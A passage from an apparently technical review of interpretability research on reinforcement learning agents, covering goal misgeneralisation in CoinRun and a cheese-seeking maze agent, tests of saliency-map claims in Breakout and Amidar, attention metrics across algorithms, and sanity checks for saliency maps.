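| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the saw feature raised the failure rate at saws from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels and left the other failure rates almost unchanged. The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. As a control, Hilton and colleagues made the saws invisible to the original network, which then failed at saws in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature produced 39% of the increase caused by making the saws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

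They reported no such edit for coins. On ordinary levels, the result of one would be hard to interpret, because an agent that stopped recognising coins could still run to the end and touch one.

Hilton and colleagues knew that a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. They offered this as their best guess about why some attributions had an unexpected sign. It also means that the attributions cannot establish how the value would change if a coin appeared without the wall.

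### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, and tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was meant to teach.

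An agent running to the end of a level often touches a displaced coin by accident, so a count of collected coins needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could simply reflect its skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues used a better control, which keeps the agent's skill the same. They made the coin invisible and counted how often the agent would have touched it. Agents that had always seen the coin at the end of the level missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

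Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that training with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates the value of a state. They compared its output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimated value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

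When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. Yet the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned that being next to the wall predicts reward. PPO uses the critic only during training, so an attribution for the critic's value does not show what the policy will pursue.

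### Which earlier claims survive

The displaced-coin result casts doubt on the idea that the coin itself raises the value in Hilton and colleagues' network, because in their levels the coin always appeared with the end of the level. It also means that a coin detector in an agent's network is not enough to show that the agent seeks coins. The result does not undermine their claim that the network detects coins, since an agent can recognise a coin and run past it. It also does not affect their claims about saws and enemies, which they tested by editing the network.

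The doubt is not a refutation, because the two teams studied different agents. Hilton and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers on the original CoinRun for 2 billion steps. Langosco and colleagues trained a larger network for 200 million steps on a slightly different version of the game, from the Procgen collection.

One mistake suggests that the first network's value did respond to coins. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which Hilton and colleagues think the network mistook for a coin, raised the value from 95% to 98% for a single step. But the shape was next to a wall, and the error did not affect the agent's behaviour. The network's weights are public, so researchers could settle the question by moving the coin and recording the network's value and the agent's route.

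### A two-by-two test

Moving the coin while leaving the end accessible shows which one an agent prefers. It does not show whether the other has any influence. A made-up level with two arms can test both. The agent starts in the middle. The left arm contains a coin or is empty, and the right arm leads to the end of the level or is blocked by a wall. The table gives the number of episodes out of 100 in which three imaginary agents go to the end of the left arm:

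| Coin in left arm | End of level | Coin-seeker | End-seeker | End first, coin second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Open | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Absent | Open | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Present | Blocked | 95 | 30 | 90 |
| Absent | Blocked | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The rows without a coin show how often each agent goes left anyway. The coin-seeker searches both arms, and the end-seeker sometimes wanders left when it cannot go right. Subtracting these counts from the counts with a coin gives the effect of the coin. This effect is 45 episodes for the coin-seeker and 0 for the end-seeker, whether the end is open or blocked. For the third agent, it is 0 when the end is open and 60 when it is blocked.

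When the end is open, the second and third agents look identical, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the third has learned nothing about coins. The blocking wall may be unfamiliar and disturb the agent, but it is there with and without the coin, so subtraction largely removes its effect. Langosco and colleagues' tests with displaced and invisible coins resemble the first two rows.

### A maze agent, studied in a better order

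Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, measured an agent's behavior before examining its network. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent, a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

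Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. In these mazes, an agent heading for the corner does not pass the cheese by accident, the way a CoinRun agent can pass the coin.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes 38% of the baseline's errors. The distances were

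- from the cheese to the top-right corner in a straight line,
- from the decision square to the cheese in steps,
- from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The first mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it but stayed close to 82% when either of the others was left out.

The third is surprising because only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that plans well. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it. The evidence for this is mixed. Of 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes, the straight-line distance from the decision square had no weight in the regression for three and the opposite sign for one. Networks trained with the cheese in only the top-right square or the top-right 2 × 2 squares did not pursue cheese outside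 the 5 × 5 corner.

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, and they identified 11 by eye that were active at the cheese's position. To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also something else.

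Eleven randomly chosen channels served as a control. Replacing the cheese channels' activations with those from a random maze changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% over all the squares of 30 mazes, compared with 0.88% when the activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For the random channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the position of the cheese changed. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was weaker than one would expect if the channels encoded only that position.

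### How far the edits could redirect the mouse

The next step was to use the channels to send the mouse somewhere. With the cheese removed, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel to a high value at the position of a chosen square. They scored the result by the probabilities p of the n actions on the direct path to that square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the path, not a success rate. If a ten-step path scores 0.695, the chance that the mouse follows it without a detour is 0.695¹⁰, or 2.6%. With a score of 0.647, the chance is 1.3%. The success rate is higher than these percentages because the mouse can still arrive after a detour.

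The edits raised the score at every distance from the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner, but squares far from that route remained hard to target. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese outside the 11 channels. Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of the edits to get the best results.

They also edited the activations with a "cheese vector", which is the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector during play made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse pursues cheese, adding it should have increased the pursuit. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the subtraction probably interferes with detecting the cheese.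 Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make this less likely.

The behavioural statistics make these limits easier to interpret. The mouse already ignored real cheese in over a quarter of the mazes, so even an edit that mimics cheese perfectly would sometimes fail.

### Why agents often learn the place

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute goal, such as reaching the corner, is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that is best for the substitute goal loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its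 average return is within α of the best possible. If α is 0.02 and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, the agent may never learn the true goal.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' simulated mazes, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. These agents did reach the corner in the test levels, so the unfamiliar levels had not simply confused them. With training methods that favour levels where the agent falls far short of the best return, having the cheese elsewhere in only 1% of levels was enough. The researchers also moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, keeping the walls and the starting point fixed. Some agents failed to get the cheese at certain positions, which an average over random mazes would hide.

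In a second game, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the substitute was an object rather than a place. Ordinary training taught the mouse to seek the cheese when only 1% of levels had the cheese and dish apart, even though Abdel Sadek and colleagues had repeated the dish's position in six input channels to make it easier to learn than the cheese. This suggests that agents give up a place less readily than an object, but the larger penalty for choosing the dish might also explain the difference. Reaching the dish ended the episode, so the mouse could no longer get the cheese, whereas a mouse that went to the corner could still look for the cheese afterwards.

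The theorem shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not why it would favour the object's usual place over the object. In CoinRun, the view follows the character, so the coin is off the screen for most of a level. Moving right is correct throughout, whether or not the agent recognises coins. This explanation does not apply to the maze, where the mouse sees everything at once. Going to one fixed corner may be an easier skill than finding a route to any square, and a mouse whose cheese never moves gets no practice at finding such routes.

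*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) presents a model of how one cue can reduce what an agent learns about another. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some in two stages with a different object in each. They then had every agent choose between pairs of objects. When the two stages' objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

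In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises these until the sum reaches a target. In the simplest case, where learning about one feature does not affect another, a feature with salience s receives the share

s² / (sum of s² over the object's features)

Brown and Young did not test position, but the same formula could apply to it. If position has a salience of 2 and appearance a salience of 1, position gets 4/5 of the value and appearance gets 1/5. An agent that must choose between the usual place and the object would then usually pick the place. If the agent has already learned position so well that the value has reached its target, further training adds no value to appearance. But the order of learning may matter less than this suggests, because a version of the model that ignored the order of the two stages predicted the agents' choices almost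 as well.

It is hard to know in advance how salient a cue will be. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and the two experiments used different objects, so neither result supports a general ranking of cues.

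Changing the reward can help if the new reward is learned from situations that separate the object from its usual place. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, had the language model GPT-4 compare recorded runs of an agent in mazes with the cheese in random places. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used it to continue the agent's training in the original mazes, where the cheese was always in a corner region. The agent then found displaced cheese more often for seven of the ten region sizes they report. The new reward did not help when the cheese in the original mazes was always in the same corner square, so that reaching the cheese and reaching the corner were the same event.

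## Breakout and Amidar: testing what saliency maps suggest

Researchers can test an idea from a saliency map by changing the game, just as moving the coin in CoinRun tested what the agent pursued. If bright bricks in Breakout mean that the agent is aiming at a gap in the wall, then when the gap moves, the bright region should move with it and the agent should aim the ball at the new position. Atrey and colleagues ran tests of this kind on three explanations, after finding that almost no one else had.

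### From a heatmap to a claim that can fail

The 46 published claims based on saliency maps came from a pool of 90 papers. All 46 assumed that the agent focuses on the bright regions, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. The three claims with further evidence show how simple a test can be. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent passed it without eating it. They also turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders. The agent still shot from the left edge and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They watched more games and found that it usually died by suffocating.

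Atrey and colleagues use a fixed form for claims, in which a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a representation, which results in a behaviour. Each part of such a claim can be wrong separately. The bricks may be salient even though the network has no representation of a tunnel, or the network may represent the tunnel without the agent ever aiming at it.

Testing such a claim requires changing the right thing, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish changes by what they leave alone:

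| Kind of change | Pixels | State of the game | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the agent somewhere else |

Most saliency methods use distortions, blurring or masking part of the screen and measuring how the output changes. The game could never produce the resulting image, so the response to it may have little to do with how the network plays. A "fat-hand" change alters everything else along with the thing under test. Which category a change belongs to depends on the claim. For example, mirroring a board preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel on the left".

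Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself using *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), which reimplements Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause a game, edit any object and resume play. HackAtari instead edits the memory of the original console. Atrey and colleagues trained A2C agents and made three kinds of saliency map: object maps, which mask whole objects; perturbation maps, which blur small areas; and gradient maps. They measured an object's saliency as the average brightness of the map in a box around it.

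### The Breakout tunnel

When a Breakout player clears a column of bricks, the ball can pass through the gap and bounce above the wall, where it destroys many bricks quickly. People have often cited this as a strategy that agents discover. Atrey and colleagues started from a frame in which the gap was bright on the saliency map. They mirrored the bricks alone, then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The bright pattern did not carry over to the mirrored gap in either case.

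They also slid the bricks sideways. The gap became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location, so the appearance of a tunnel alone could not explain it.

This counts against the claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels wherever they are, but it may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. Breakout is symmetric, so an ideal player would do equally well in a position and its mirror image. But a network has to learn this symmetry from experience, and an agent that always digs on one side rarely sees a tunnel on the other. The target-seeking robot had the same difficulty with its list of targets, because nothing in its network made it treat the slots alike.

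The test also measures only saliency, not where the agent sends the ball. Tosch and colleagues had measured this earlier with a PPO agent. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, which left a tunnel one hit short of completion, and recorded how long the agent took to remove the last brick. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent removed bricks in one central column very quickly, and those in the column to its left and some in the upper left somewhat more slowly. The remaining bricks all took about equally long. When they watched the agent play, it sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like.

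The fast central column could therefore just be where the ball goes anyway. A useful baseline is how often the ball reaches each column when no column has a tunnel. If an almost finished tunnel does not increase the number of hits on its column, the agent is not aiming at it. This comparison tests the popular claim directly and needs no saliency map.

### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, a player walks along a grid of tracks and earns points for each new segment while avoiding five enemies. The saliency maps nearly always highlighted the agent's figure, and often highlighted the on-screen score just as strongly. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or might use the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since the game plays out identically every time. They combined these ideas into the claim that the agent uses the score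 as a guide to follow similar paths.

They changed the displayed score in four ways during the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged the results over 50 samples. Play worsened to different degrees, usually because the agent died earlier, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

| Displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
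|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the highest correlation for object maps, 0.274, accounts for only 7.5% of the variance (0.274²). In the paper's text, all but one of the object-map correlations are described as statistically insignificant, but in its table only the fixed score's correlation is insignificant (p = 0.20). The other three p-values are below 0.001.

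Neither reading should carry much weight. The p-values match those expected from 1,000 independent observations, but successive steps of a game are far from independent. The way Atrey and colleagues handled early deaths may also have created some correlation. When an agent died, they kept its reward at the last value and set the saliency to zero, so both would fall below the original run for the rest of the 1,000 steps.

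A simple controller shows how behaviour can change while saliency does not. Let an agent go up when

0.02 · score − 2

is positive, and down otherwise. At a score of 50 the result is −1 and it goes down. At 150 the result is +1 and it goes up. A gradient map measures how much the result changes per point of score, which is 0.02 in both cases. Atrey and colleagues are therefore right that saliency does not determine behaviour. But the map of this controller is also correct, since the score does affect what it does. In the real agent, too, the score was salient and changing it changed the play. The experiment undermines the step from "the score matters" to "the agent uses the score as a guide".

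Fragility could explain even the agent's worse play. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, filled in a single track segment at the start of Amidar for a DQN agent. This brought the agent closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by a factor of about ten. If such a harmless change can ruin an agent's play, a strange score might do so even if the agent doesn't use the score to guide its actions. The missing control would change an uninformative part of the screen by a similar amount.

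### Enemies close to the player

The third claim was that enemies near the player are more salient because the agent has learned to spot and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved enemies closer or farther away. For object maps the slopes were close to zero, between −0.008 and 0.004 in ordinary play and between −0.033 and 0.013 after the moves. Since the size of a slope depends on the units of saliency, the correlations are easier to judge. A negative value means that nearer enemies were brighter:

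| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, ordinary play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 for the second enemy is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would match its reported p-value of 0.35. With that correction, the object maps show no consistent pattern. In the perturbation maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer (p < 10⁻⁸ for each), which is the pattern the observers thought they saw. The paper reports no correlation for this method either, despite these results.

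It largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that distance was not the cause. A blur centred on a nearby enemy may also have covered part of the player, which is almost always salient, but this should have happened with moved enemies too. The second half of the test was also weaker, because the published correlations and p-values for four of the enemies imply only about 110 to 150 measurements each, too few to reliably detect a correlation below roughly 0.17. The first enemy had more data, and its correlation of −0.126 in the perturbation maps was significant (p = 0.01).

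Avoidance, the last part of the claim, also needs a behavioural test. In the original Amidar, enemies follow fixed loops, so an agent can survive by memorising where they will be. Tosch and colleagues changed how the enemies moved and started them close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well, but they noticed that it was using the jump button, which lets the player pass enemies unharmed. When they disabled jumping, the agent died quickly unless the enemies followed their usual loops. They concluded that the agent had memorised the enemies' paths more than it had learned to avoid enemies.

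### How far the criticism reaches

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but not for explaining. Saulières, whose survey lists 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents, refers readers to them for a detailed analysis. Atrey and colleagues experimented with only one algorithm and two games, and they call their choice of model arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method. They also picked the three claims they tested for being interesting, so their results show that a plausible claim can be wrong, but not how often such claims are. That is reason enough to test each claim before relying on it.

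The method also has limits. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well on agents with memory, which may retain what they saw before a change. Many environments have no equivalent of Toybox, although in a game like Breakout a researcher could edit the image instead.

### Turning heatmaps into numbers

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept these criticisms and try to make saliency maps more dependable. They add up the saliency of all pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball, and call the result the agent's attention to that object. (This is a measure of saliency and has nothing to do with the attention mechanism in transformers.) Their main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the units that contributed to it, layer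 by layer, down to the pixels. The attention to object j is

h(j) = average over images x of [sum over units k of R(k, x) · R(j, k, x)]

Each k is a unit in the last hidden layer, and R(k, x) is unit k's contribution to the output for image x. R(j, k, x) is the total contribution of object j's pixels to unit k. To reduce noise, the sum includes only the units that together account for 90% of the output.

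For example, suppose two units contribute 0.7 and 0.3 to the output. The bricks contribute 0.6 to the first unit and 0.1 to the second, and the ball contributes 0.2 and 0.5. The attention to the bricks is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the attention to the ball is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29.

Adding up relevance over pixels favours large objects. If a wall has 1,000 pixels with a relevance of 0.0005 each, its total is 0.5, while a ball with 4 pixels at 0.05 each totals only 0.2, although each ball pixel is a hundred times as relevant. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) introduced an earlier version of the measure, which averaged over an object's pixels and would rank the ball first. The 2025 paper reports that doubling the size of the ball in a version of Pong raised attention to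 it even before any training. A figure such as "60% on the bricks" therefore means little on its own, but comparing two agents on the same images is fair.

The paper's five safeguards address this and other problems:

1. Researchers replace the impression of a heatmap with a number for each object.
2. They compare agents that differ in a known respect, so that an object's size or colour affects both sides equally.
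3. They check whether differences in attention go with differences in behaviour.
4. They follow attention throughout training on a fixed set of 50 images, so that any change must come from the network's weights.
5. They repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

The third safeguard addresses Atrey and colleagues' main demand. The fourth shows that a measure responds to training, but not that it responds to what the agent has learned about the task. Random networks are a useful control here.

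### Bricks and the learning algorithm

Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average. Early in training, before their scores improved, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle. By the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Poor play does not explain the difference, because QR-DQN reached about the same score as A2C and PPO, roughly 400, while DQN reached about 200.

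To see whether this mattered, they recoloured the bricks and measured

change = (score after recolouring − original score) / original score

DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1, which is total failure, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. No algorithm's score changed noticeably, so the DQN agents do not fail after every change to the screen. Atrey and colleagues' Amidar experiment had no such control.

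The result does not show that A2C and PPO are robust in general, since PPO's Breakout score collapsed when Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball red. Each algorithm seems vulnerable to changes in the objects it attends to. The result also does not show what DQN uses the bricks for. An agent that plans its shots around the remaining bricks would fail the recolouring test, and so would one that is merely confused by unfamiliar shades of grey.

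Beylier and colleagues suspected that the reason was the replay buffer, the store of past moments from which DQN and QR-DQN draw their training examples. A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. A large buffer lets an agent learn many times from rare but informative events, which may tie its estimates to particular brick patterns. To test this, they trained agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 moments, three for each size. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably only part of the reason.

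The algorithms also had distinct attention profiles in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. To test this, Beylier and colleagues used a statistic, R, that is 0 when profiles are no more alike within an algorithm than between algorithms, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. It lay between 0.80 and 0.93 in the four games. For the p-value, they shuffled the algorithm labels 99 times and counted how often the shuffled data separated at least as well:

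p = (1 + number of such shuffles) / (1 + 99)

With 99 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/100, even if no shuffle does as well. The paper's text correctly gives p = 0.01, but its figure captions give p < 0.01. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible value would be 0.0001. The high values of R leave little doubt that the difference is real, so the error affects only how strong the evidence looks.

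DQN and QR-DQN also favored the bricks in gradient maps, perturbation maps and SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an image. A2C and PPO appeared to attend more to the bricks under SmoothGrad than under the other methods. Beylier and colleagues think saliency from the ball or the score spills over into the bricks, which cover much of the space between the two.

### Mirrored positions in DQN and PPO

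If algorithms differ in what they attend to, they may also differ in which situations they treat as alike, and this bears on the mirrored tunnel. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, published in June, examined this in a maze with six successive left-or-right choices. They call two states symmetric if some transformation g of states and actions leaves the task unchanged:

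P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), g(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

P is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and r is the reward. In Breakout, g would mirror the screen and swap the left and right actions.

Halvagal and colleagues trained a DQN and a PPO network whose architectures differed only at the output, then compared each network's internal activity in every pair of states. DQN's activity was similar in symmetric states, while PPO's was similar in states with the same best action, whether or not they were symmetric. Of all pairs, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% had the same best action. Most symmetric pairs (62%) also had the same best action, so DQN's activity was bound to be somewhat similar in states with the same best action. But only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were symmetric, so symmetry cannot explain the similarity in PPO's activity.

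DQN and PPO differ both in how they collect data and in what they learn to predict. To separate these differences, the researchers trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which estimates action values like DQN but learns from its current play like PPO, without a replay buffer. In a smaller maze, SARSA's activity resembled DQN's, so the replay buffer isn't needed to produce that activity, even though it influences how much DQN attends to the bricks in Breakout. Training a SARSA agent on Breakout would show whether estimating values also raises attention to the bricks.

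This is another reason a policy might not treat mirrored tunnels alike. Two mirrored Breakout positions have the same value, but if left is the best action in one, right is the best in the other. A network that groups situations by value can put them together, while one that groups them by action has to keep them apart, even if it plays both well. Atrey and colleagues used A2C, which trains a policy directly, as PPO does. If A2C also groups states by action, we should expect its saliency to be asymmetric, and a DQN agent might have given a different result.

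The argument is still tentative. Halvagal and colleagues did not test A2C or compare saliency maps. In their maze, symmetric states also have equal values, so DQN may be grouping states by value rather than by symmetry. Testing pairs of states that have equal values but are not symmetric would distinguish between these explanations. In Pong, DQN's activity was only slightly more similar for positions that were top-to-bottom mirror images than for random pairs, and PPO's was no more similar.

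### A second ball that earns nothing

Beylier and colleagues next kept the algorithm fixed and varied the reward. They built three versions of Pong for A2C agents: ordinary Pong, one with an extra ball worth no points, and one where the agent gained a point for hitting the extra ball and lost a point for missing it. Agents in the first two versions attended mainly to the original ball, and those in the third attended more to the extra ball. But agents in the second version still gave the extra ball some attention, even though it was worth no points.

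To test whether this affected the agents' play, the researchers set up 100 trials in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Across 20 agents per version, they more often hit the ball that received more attention. Agents trained with the worthless ball still hit it in some trials.

Beylier and colleagues treat this as an unintended strategy that attention can reveal, but the agents may have had trouble telling the balls apart. One ball was light grey and the other yellow, and the program converted the screen to greyscale before the agent saw it. The usual conversion formula gives the balls brightness values of 236 and about 226 out of 255. In the version with the worthless ball, both balls also moved by the same rules. The best clue was perhaps the opponent's paddle, which always followed the original ball.

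Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with the colours exchanged, and the attention pattern stayed the same. This shows that neither colour attracts attention by itself, but not that agents could easily tell the colours apart. Giving the balls clearly different shades would test this. Making the extra ball invisible, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, would show how often agents hit it by accident.

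### Buttons that move

The last experiment uses a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The arm has to press one of four buttons, indicated by the colour of a display. The agent sees the scene and also senses the arm's position and movement (proprioception). PPO agents attended more to proprioception than to vision. Since the buttons never moved, Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where to reach and needed to look only at the display.

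The researchers trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. Agents with moving buttons attended to them significantly more (p = 0.009), by 1.31 standard deviations. They call this a paired t-test, but the figures match a t-test for two separate groups, which is the appropriate test here. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the researchers describe that test as inconclusive.

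The larger problem is that the agents with moving buttons hardly learned the task. They scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the others, so their greater attention to the buttons may be typical of agents that are still failing. Memorising positions also works well when the buttons never move. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and record where the arm goes. If it reaches for the old positions, the agents were relying on memory.

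## Random networks and random maps as controls for saliency

When a test in the game contradicts an explanation based on a heatmap, either the heatmap or someone's reading of it could be wrong. Researchers can test the heatmap on its own with two controls. They can give the network random weights and check that the heatmap changes, or they can score random heatmaps and check that the real ones score better.

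### Randomising the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed the first control for image classifiers:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
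4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Fully randomising a network removes everything it learned but keeps its architecture. If a saliency method produces the same map for the randomised network as for the trained one, the map cannot reflect what the network learned, though it may still reflect the architecture. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes such a map as probably generic.

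Adebayo and colleagues used three measures of similarity between maps. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by saliency and compares the two rankings. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the average, spread and covariance of the values in small windows. The third measure correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small cell. Identical maps score 1 on all three measures, and unrelated maps should score close to 0.

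Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, which scales the features in the last convolutional layer by their effect on the output. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues traced this resemblance to convolution. In a one-layer network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is distinctive at edges even with random filters. A heatmap that outlines a bird may therefore reflect only the edges in the image, not what the network has learned.

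With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. For example, if four pixels score 4, 3, 2 and 1 before randomisation and 4, −3, −2 and 1 afterwards, the rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values and 0.2 for the signed ones.

A random network's saliency map can still look like the input because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are. The problem is especially likely with Atari screens, because when the reference image is black, only the objects can be bright in the map.

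A second test by Adebayo and colleagues trains a network on shuffled labels. The network memorises them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when applied to such a network. For a game-playing agent, the nearest equivalent would be to train one agent on shuffled rewards and another on the real ones, then compare their saliency maps on the same recorded screens.

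### Five methods on four Atari agents

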